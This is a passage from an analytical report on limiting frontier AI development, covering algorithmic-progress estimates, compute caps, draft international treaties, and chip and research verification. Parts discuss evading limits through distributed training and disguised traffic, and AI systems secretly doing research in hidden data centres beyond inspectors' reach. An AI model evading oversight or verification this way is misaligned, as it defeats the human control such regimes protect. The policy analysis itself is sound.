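The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only improvements in pre-training. The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The line implied a 30,000-fold gain each year for a score of 45, but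 only a twofold gain for a score of 50. A weighted average came to 57, or roughly 60, while the median was 16. Scher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

A single unusual model can distort these lines. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a score that Grok 4 had reached in July with about 130 times as much. xAI had probably used far more compute than it needed, since methods did not improve 130-fold in under three months. Scher left Grok 4 out of the main analysis because there was no reliable estimate of its compute, but a critic objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, caused a similar problem. Without those two, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

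Distillation also raises the estimates, because researchers usually count only the student's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, but someone had to train the teacher first. For this reason, Scher distinguishes catching up with existing capabilities from advancing the frontier. Catching up is faster because developers can learn from the leading model and know the goal is achievable.

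Estimates from other methods mostly fall between 3 and 10. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, estimates about 6. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

Under a limit, progress would at first follow the catch-up rate, because developers could train capped models on the outputs of today's best models unless the law forbade it. Once the capped models had caught up, they would have no stronger model to learn from, and progress would slow to the frontier rate. A regulator could delay the catching up by counting the compute used to train the stronger model towards the capped model's total, but it would then have to find out which models had produced a developer's training data.

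### Would methods improve as fast under a limit?

All these rates come from a period when developers used more compute each year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the measured progress depended on that growth. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and measured how much compute each one saved. Most cut the compute needed by less than half, and together they cut it by less than a factor of ten at this small scale.

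The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. Its efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that an early Transformer had a 352-fold advantage at the compute levels of 2023. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at large scale, contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 that the researchers could account for.

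Much of what looked like a stream of new inventions may therefore have been two inventions that became more useful as compute grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also concludes from the paper that the measured gains would have been much smaller without the extra compute. A limit would stop the Transformer's advantage from growing, though it would keep the advantage it has now.

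Gundlach and colleagues suggest in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that progress may be as slow as 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held fixed. At that rate, models trained under the 10²⁴ limit would need 13 years to match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Progress under a real limit would probably be faster, because developers could still improve their data. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of recent progress, and notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 although training compute grew little. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data or post-training in their experiments. Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation.

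Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He listed 36 innovations used in pre-training two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute was used in the research that introduced each one. About half needed no more than eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these had to run on many chips at once.

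However, the study gives every innovation equal weight and leaves out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale. That testing matters because many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI (quoted by Epoch AI). The study also covers only open models, whose developers may work differently from OpenAI or Anthropic.

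The history of the Transformer fits both sets of findings. Its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, 25,000 times less than the 10²⁴ limit. They could have invented it under almost any proposed limit, but nobody could have seen its full value without training much larger models.

A limit on the size of each run would also leave companies with plenty of compute for research. A company with 50,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours, so it could test new ideas at the largest permitted scale almost twice a day. It could become very good at training below the limit, though it would not learn which ideas worked better above it. To slow research itself, a government would have to limit each company's total compute. That would probably have more effect over time, because the amount of hardware used to develop innovations has roughly doubled every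 year. Barnett projects that the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer the most direct forecast. They modelled slower growth in OpenAI's spending rather than a legal limit, but their equations also apply to a limit. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and efficiency improves as developers run more experiments. In terms of logarithmic growth rates,

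growth in horizon = 0.45 × (growth in training compute + growth in efficiency)

growth in efficiency = 0.95 × growth in experimental compute

The 0.45 exponent comes from comparing small and large versions of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. It means that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth rate of time horizons.

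Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, models with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years for models with an 80% chance, because harder milestones come later and more of the time before them falls after growth slows.

A legal limit on single runs would stop growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. By these equations, horizons would then grow about half as fast as before (0.95 ÷ 1.95 ≈ 49%), after an initial drop if the limit was below today's largest runs. If the government froze experimental compute too, growth would eventually stop. That result depends on the assumption that research is limited only by compute, so the model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving their successors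 without more hardware.

The time horizons METR measures have since grown faster than the trend the forecast started from. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that horizons would keep doubling about every seven months until compute growth slowed. Starting from one hour in March 2025, that gives about seven hours in November 2026, but METR measured up to 27. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but growth has also sped up, from just over threefold a year to about tenfold. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier METR update, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures do not yet show that slowdown.

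Faster spending on compute does not seem to explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that this spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Compute and horizons grew at nearly the same rate before 2025, so the model would predict that horizons grow perhaps three- to fivefold a year, not tenfold.

METR's study of Anthropic suggests that the model leaves out how much AI speeds up research. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company's pace roughly doubled (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), that extra compute did not cause the increase, and that METR credited about 80% of it to AI doing research. If that is right, the forecast delays are probably too long. But METR's trend may overstate progress on real work, as Naam argues, and the forecast's main claim remains untested because compute growth has not slowed.

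### What a limit on single training runs leaves out

Developers could evade a limit by **spreading training over many sites**. This could make an oversized run much harder to find, though it would still be illegal because a FLOP limit counts the whole run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts a year needs about 8,000 chips. They would be conspicuous in one building, but if they were split between 80 sites with 100 chips each, every site might be too small for inspectors to monitor. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but companies and smaller groups continue to publish better methods.

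Barnett suggests that regulators could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters or start monitoring smaller ones. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between sites, though a capable violator might disguise it. Each step would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under supervision.

**Using more compute at inference** gets around the limit legally. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work longer on each answer, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If g is 10, that one change shortened the time the limit would remain effective by a year. Developers can also use inference to generate training data for the next model.

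A regulator would therefore have to monitor how companies run models as well as how they train them. Monitoring would be easier if dangerous capabilities needed enormous amounts of inference, because only large data centres that are already monitored could supply it. A task that needed only a few chips for a few days would be almost impossible to police.

**AI systems that do AI research** would raise g. If they doubled the speed at which methods improve, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and capped models would match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.8 years instead of 5.7. Better AI could then improve methods faster still. Progress would accelerate if each doubling of developers' total research effort more than doubled efficiency, but would eventually slow if the gain were smaller than that.

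Estimates of this return fall on both sides of the dividing line. Epoch AI's essay argues that compute would probably hold the process back, but gives about a 15% chance of a roughly 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year. At that speed, the 10²⁴ limit would last about six and a half months.

A regulator would therefore have to restrict some research as well as training. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that compute limits and research restrictions would each fail without the other. Scher considers clusters of about eight H100s too small for anyone to find reliably. Large-scale tests of new methods would be easier to detect, which would help a regulator if, as the evidence suggests, the best ideas need such tests. But AI systems that do research would be harder to track than human researchers, because anyone with the weights can copy them.

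### How governments could lose the option of restraint

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder, sorts them into four groups and judges how easily governments could undo each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Tampering with chip monitoring |
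| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and inference scaling | Distributed training; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without human help | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

The developments also make one another worse. Chips that governments lose track of become more useful as algorithms improve. If a dangerous model leaks, inspectors have to look for computers that can run it as well as those that can train one.

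Barnett considers the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse because the weights are a computer file. At about a terabyte, the largest open models fit on a portable drive and take a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second. A copy can run on a few chips without contacting the developer, so cutting off the supply of large clusters would not stop people from using it. A government could order websites to remove the file, but it could not find every private copy.

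Proving that an unreleased model has been deleted is hard for a similar reason. Developers keep many copies on different chips during training and save intermediate versions, and someone might have taken any of these.

Since nobody knows where the point of no return lies, Barnett wants governments to act early. They would track AI chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in few places, develop ways to monitor chip use, require companies to report their models' capabilities, and open talks between the United States and China. Barnett expects these steps to be a small burden compared with a halt, though the burden would fall more heavily on some people than others. For example, one proposal would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips, so they would have to rent from large cloud companies instead.

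Barnett and Scher both work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The top of the 3-to-60 range, the study of 36 innovations and the list of 15 developments all come from MIRI staff. This is a reason to give weight to evidence from elsewhere, though it does not make their results wrong. Barnett also found that small clusters are enough for much research, which would make a halt harder to enforce.

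Some of that evidence suggests that the time left to impose an effective limit is running out more slowly than Barnett fears. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow the improvement of algorithms, in which case a limit would to some extent slow the progress that would otherwise weaken it. Barnett's argument for acting early could also be made at almost any date, because there will always be some unknown point of no return ahead. It therefore supports minor precautions better than a disruptive halt at a particular time.

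Other evidence suggests that there may be less time left for a limit on training to work. Barnett's plan leaves today's models in use, but its definition of a dangerous model includes any that could substantially help develop a more harmful successor. If the models behind Anthropic's speed-up already meet that definition, a limit on training would come too late to be enough by itself, and governments would also have to control how companies use their existing models.

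## What would an international agreement contain, and how would it be checked?

An agreement to halt frontier AI development would have to limit training runs, bring most of the world's AI chips under inspection and restrict some research. Governments can already find the largest data centres, but they cannot yet confirm with much confidence what the chips inside are doing. Limits on research would be even harder to check. No such agreement exists as of December 2026, so the details here come from proposals.

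### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) is a full draft treaty written for MIRI. Its 15 articles are meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows which training run would first produce such a system, so the treaty restricts the steps that lead to it.

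The central rule would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and could use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing before it started. Smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty's technical body could exempt some larger ones, for example in medicine or self-driving cars.

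By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the ban line. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, partly because nobody can recall the open-weight ones. But a company could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, which is about 2% of gpt-oss-120B's original training compute. Scher and colleagues set the line this low to leave room for better methods, assuming a threefold efficiency gain each year. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, that margin would run out much sooner.

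Each country would have 120 days to locate every group of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a declared, monitored site. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The threshold also fits the training limits. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s running efficiently would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. At the chip speed assumed earlier, those times would be 18 days and five years.

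Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor the machines to make them.

The treaty would also prohibit or monitor research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, helps people train them outside monitored sites, or improves AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general capabilities.

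An executive council would govern all this. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any decision. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them.

Any member could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this article, gives the inspected state no right to refuse. This veto is a serious flaw because these two countries would be the most capable of cheating. The draft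 partly makes up for it by protecting whistleblowers and forbidding members to interfere with each other's satellites and other intelligence gathering.

Enforcement would normally begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could take "protective actions", including sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, even against a country that had never signed. The other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. They argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and lets the treaty set limits on such actions. States might not agree to these terms, or might not enforce them if they did.

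The draft concentrates on training because of an assumption made in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously do much to help build superintelligence. That assumption may already be out of date. After the speed-up at Anthropic, a treaty signed now would probably need stricter rules on using existing models.

### Milder designs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let frontier development continue under supervision. Government AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would choose a compute threshold and test models above it during development. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management.

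The proposal gives no figure for the threshold. Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000, so experts who agree on using a threshold can still disagree widely about what it would cover.

A conditional treaty also depends on evaluations, which the UK institute has said cannot certify a system as safe. As with Amodei's principles, much would depend on how regulators treated doubtful cases. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to "be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

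*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agreement modelled on the control of nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts nuclear exports to any state that does not accept its safeguards. In the AI version, an international agency would set standards and check that national regulators applied them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to states that failed the check. A state that later complied could buy chips again. Since chips go out of date within a few years, states would have a continuing reason to comply.

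Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, existing chip controls and fears of espionage. That would make it easier to set up, but it would leave out the second-largest AI power, which can increasingly make its own chips. Getting it working could also take a long time, since the IAEA needed 13 years from its founding to agree on its model for inspections.

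The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes a "Plan A" in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

Plan A would prohibit runaway self-improvement, but AI would continue to advance. A podcast summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, says that even with the slowdown, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* compares the plan to an arms control deal that would free each side from worrying that the other was cutting corners.

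Plan A and MIRI's draft treat research in opposite ways. Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* reports that Plan A would make AI research transparent and let many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier. This should make secret projects less rewarding and keep a small group from monopolising superintelligence. MIRI's draft would ban publishing or teaching prohibited research, because better methods would let a violator succeed with fewer chips. Transparency suits an agreement that manages continued progress, but a treaty meant to stop capabilities from advancing has more reason to keep methods from spreading.

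| Proposal | What it forbids | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; larger chip clusters outside monitored sites; some research | The United States and China, by consensus | No fixed date; possibly after decades, once development is safe |
| Conditional safety treaty | Further development of a model that auditors find unacceptably risky | National AI safety institutes | No fixed date |
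| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Sales of advanced chips in large quantities to states that fail the agency's checks | The agency sets standards; chip-exporting states control sales | A state's exclusion ends when it complies |
| Plan A | Runaway self-improvement by AI | The United States and China, jointly | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 |

### How an agreement would end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the terms for ending eight arms control and environmental agreements. None includes a test for ending the treaty once its purpose has been achieved. Most have a time limit, a right to withdraw, or both. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, ran for 15 years with an option to extend. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but it let a country leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme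 interests, and the United States withdrew in 2002. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise its withdrawal.

Governments would ideally relax a limit on AI when the danger had fallen, but every way of deciding when to do so has problems. A fixed date is easy to check, but it could arrive before AI was any safer, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Governments could count AI accidents, but a low count over a few years with today's models would not show that stronger ones were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause accidents on purpose. Progress in safety research is a better guide in principle, though experts disagree about how much would be enough.

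Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing its limits. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments could not agree on them in time, they could extend the limits by two years or let the limits end.

A fixed training limit might keep new models below today's best for only two or three years. To keep them there for five, the agreement would have to lower the limit over time or restrict research too. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under a fixed limit.

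MIRI's draft has no time limit. It suggests lifting the restrictions after alignment researchers have had several years of success and agree that their methods work on superintelligence. It also calls for strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored development project. These conditions are so demanding that the treaty could easily outlast the governments that signed it.

The two proposals also differ on early withdrawal. Finke would require four months' notice, roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI's draft requires 12 months, and the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues also mention that the United States and China could each hold an off switch for the other's clusters. A short notice period makes an agreement easier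 to sign, but it means each side can rely less on the other's promise.

### Checking the chips

Governments would need several layers of checks, because each covers only part of the problem.

| Layer | Main methods | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Counting new chips | Factory and sales records; inspectors at plants | Governments could begin now |
| Finding existing chips | Sales records, satellite images, power data, informants | Good for sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents; poor below 100 |
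| Inspecting data centres | Resident inspectors, seals, cameras | Long established at nuclear sites |
| Telling training from inference | Power and network measurements; slower connections between chips | Partly ready |
| Checking that only approved work runs | Reruns of declared work, code review, secure chips | Needs development |

Counting new chips is the easiest part of verification, because so few factories make them. AI chips are also easy to tell from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory. Belfield suggests that a register could start with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. A treaty with China would have to add Huawei and SMIC. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent. It let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants for up to 13 years and weigh or x-ray some of the vehicles that left.

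Finding chips that are already in use gets harder as the sites get smaller. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and its power lines show up on satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. They estimate that countries could register clusters of 100 chips by about day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. The treaty's 120-day deadline therefore looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters.

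Smuggled chips also make verification harder, because the United States may not know where they are. The Chinese government could find many of them, but the United States would want proof that China had declared everything.

Even the most thorough inspections would leave some risk of secret training. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about a month. The same site would need almost eight years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and someone might well reveal it in that time. Governments could therefore rule out secret runs as large as today's largest much more confidently than smaller runs that break the limit.

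Once a site has declared its chips, inspectors can count them, seal the equipment and install cameras. The IAEA already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Occasional visits would not be enough for AI, because a site with 50,000 chips could complete a prohibited run in about 14 hours.

Inspectors would then have to distinguish training from inference. In training, the chips constantly exchange updates to the model, so they need very fast connections. Inference requires much less traffic between chips. Inspectors could measure this traffic or have the operator install slower cables, which would let the site run finished models but make large-scale training impractical. This works with the methods of 2025, but it would work less well if developers learned to train over slow connections, which is one reason MIRI's draft restricts research on distributed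 training. Reinforcement learning is also harder to distinguish from inference, because the model spends much of the training run attempting tasks, which is itself inference.

The last layer is to confirm that the chips do only approved work. The operator could keep a record of what they did, and inspectors could rerun parts of it to see whether the results matched. Suppose inspectors pick n moments at random, and the operator has lied about a share f of the time. Then

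chance of picking at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Fourteen hours is 0.16% of a year. To have a 95% chance of catching one prohibited run of that length, inspectors would need about 1,900 checks a year, or roughly five a day, which seems manageable for software. However, the calculation assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record, which current technology cannot yet guarantee.

Secure chips could eventually report on their own work, which would reduce the number of inspectors needed on site. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that features able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions could be ready within months. They had seen little progress by late 2025. Until better chips are available, the draft would keep inspectors on site and require operators to switch off any hardware that could not be adequately checked.

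### Why research is harder to check

Satellites cannot detect a training method that is still only an idea, or a small experiment that needs only a few chips. A researcher may also do legal and illegal work on the same computer, and an inspector would have to understand the work to tell them apart.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier development. Governments could keep in touch with a large share of these staff, which would make compliance easier to check. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions have at least a basic technical knowledge of AI.

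In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher lists 28 possible measures in four groups:

- Eight are meant to expose or deter secret projects. They include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and short-notice searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff and allows challenge inspections, although no country has ever used the latter.
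- Twelve apply to organisations with known expertise, such as OpenAI. Governments could station auditors there or have an AI system review the code. The US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.
- Five check the work that declared chips do, for example by reviewing training code for unfamiliar methods. START offers a partial precedent, since it made the two sides share data from their missile tests.
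- Three try to stop the spread of algorithms, data and models that can do AI research. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, added hacking software to its list.

Whistleblower schemes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could start soon, and Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the best ways of finding secret projects. Paying whistleblowers could help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known companies, Scher prefers automated review of code and of the questions people put to AI models. The reviewing program could show human inspectors only suspected violations. But each government would need to know that the program worked well, that nobody had tricked it and that it had checked all the relevant code.

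Reviewing training code helps inspectors detect forbidden research through the chips it uses, which are easier to monitor than the research itself. Someone might develop a forbidden method on a small hidden cluster, but applying it at scale would normally take a large one. If all the large clusters were under inspection, the method would have to appear in code that inspectors read. They would miss a method used only on hidden chips.

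A law could also discourage research that inspectors would never detect. Most scientists don't want to go to prison, and investors would avoid an illegal industry. Scher guesses that frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. If methods had been improving tenfold a year and the ban cut the pace to a tenth on a logarithmic scale, they would improve about 1.26-fold a year, and a 10²⁴ limit would hold for about 27 years instead of 2.7. The figure is speculative, but it explains why MIRI considers a ban on research worthwhile even if some people break it.

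The estimate is more plausible while people do most of the research. The threat of prison would not deter an AI system, which could work in a hidden data centre without colleagues who might report it. Its operators could still be punished, but a secret project would need far fewer people. If AI did all the work, inspectors would have to rely on finding chips, including those in the small clusters they are least likely to detect.

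### Secrets, surveillance and concentrated power

Inspections would expose commercial secrets. Under MIRI's draft, a developer seeking approval for a medium-sized run would have to show inspectors all its training code and data. The site would log inspectors' access, and they could not take storage devices away, but inspectors could still remember a valuable method. This kind of worry has blocked inspections before. Belfield recounts that in the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

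Military data centres are harder to check. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access to sensitive sites and use more automated checks. This would protect secrets, but a rival might suspect that the most sensitive sites were also the most likely places to hide a project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different rules for different sites could seem unfair.

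Researchers would lose privacy and freedom. Governments could interview them, track their job changes and install monitoring software on their work devices. The definition of forbidden research might also change after someone had started a project. Scher warns that bad actors could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could do damage by applying them badly. Whistleblower channels carry little of this risk, so a cautious government could start with them.

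Scher and colleagues reply that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict nuclear research and carry out extensive surveillance. They propose limiting new powers to narrow purposes and making their use more transparent. They mainly argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They say a halt would give the public time to decide how to govern that technology.

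This is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but others would see the treaty as a definite loss of freedom to guard against an unlikely danger. The argument also compares the treaty only with having no agreement, but a less intrusive treaty might prevent the same outcome.

The draft gives the United States and China unusual power over other countries. Either could refuse permission for a medium-sized training run in France or India. The technical body would also have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered, so they would see a French company's declarations even though France had no vote on the council. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can act quickly, and say that it could admit more members later. Each new member would also have a veto, so adding members would make it harder to tighten the thresholds when methods improved,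 unless the council stopped deciding by consensus.

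## Would rival states join an agreement and keep to it?

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents, but neither government has publicly proposed a limit on training frontier models. If they agreed to one, each would be tempted to exceed it in secret. The agreement would hold only if each could detect cheating in time to respond, or if both feared the technology enough not to want to cheat.

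### How far behind the followers are

A country that pauses alone risks losing its lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a larger gap in hacking ability, but it was published a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Finke assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months, and the AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months.

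Comparisons of public models probably understate the American lead, because US companies keep stronger models in-house. Anthropic, for example, held back Mythos for four months. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but outsiders know little about them.

The lead also depends on how much the followers learn from the leader. The AI Futures Project believes much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods discovered in the United States, so it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Washington accuses Chinese developers of copying American systems through distillation, while Beijing calls the accusation groundless and distillation standard industry practice, according to JawaPos' *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026). Theft could close the gap faster. The AI Futures Project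 warns that American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state's hackers, so China might get superhuman AI soon after an American company built it.

### What would happen if the leader stopped

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances in two ways. It does its own research at speed a, and each month it also closes a fraction δ of its gap with the leader by learning from the leader's work. If the gap is G when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

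T = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG / a

Suppose the gap is 6 units and the follower gains 1 unit a month, so it is six months behind. Of each month's gain, 0.8 comes from copying the leader and 0.2 from its own research. After the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes. It gains only 0.6 a month when the gap is 3 units, and little more than 0.2 by the end. Here u is 4 and δ is 0.133, so catching up takes about 12 months instead of six.

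In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up over time, a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up must get 81% of its initial progress from the leader. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and calculated the 81% from it, so the model is not independent evidence for either figure. The share depends heavily on the size of the lead. In the simpler version above, a follower four months behind would have to get 94% of its progress from the leader, and one eight months behind would have to get 58%. If China relied entirely on its own research, a six-month lead would give the United States only six months before China caught up.

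### How long a joint pause could last

Gan then asks when two rivals would keep to a joint pause. Each country gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances undetected while the other pauses, it gets 3.2 and the one that paused gets 0.6. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that companies face, except that the countries can pay for monitoring. If one catches the other cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0.

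Let q be the chance of catching a cheat in time. Cheating then pays

3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q

which is no better than the 2.5 for complying once q reaches 32%. The countries therefore don't need perfect inspections, but they do need enough time for inspections to work. Neither will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating. At the price Gan assumes, the most they would both pay for would detect a secret programme after 18 months on average. That gives a 32% chance of detection only if they have at least 6.9 months before the cheat catches up.

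In the example, a secret programme that starts on the first day of the pause takes 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models, which is also the time available to detect it. That time shrinks as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips while their models stay the same. Compute doubles every six months, so a programme that starts a year into the pause has four times as much compute to close the same gap, and it catches up in 8.6 months. One that starts after two years catches up in 5.7 months. The time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating is a greater burden than cooperation is worth.

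| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never holds |

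Matched safety research helps because it makes the joint pause safer, so keeping the pause is worth giving up more. In the case with cheaper monitoring, the model stops at month 31.8 because a cheating state would by then have too little time to catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended.

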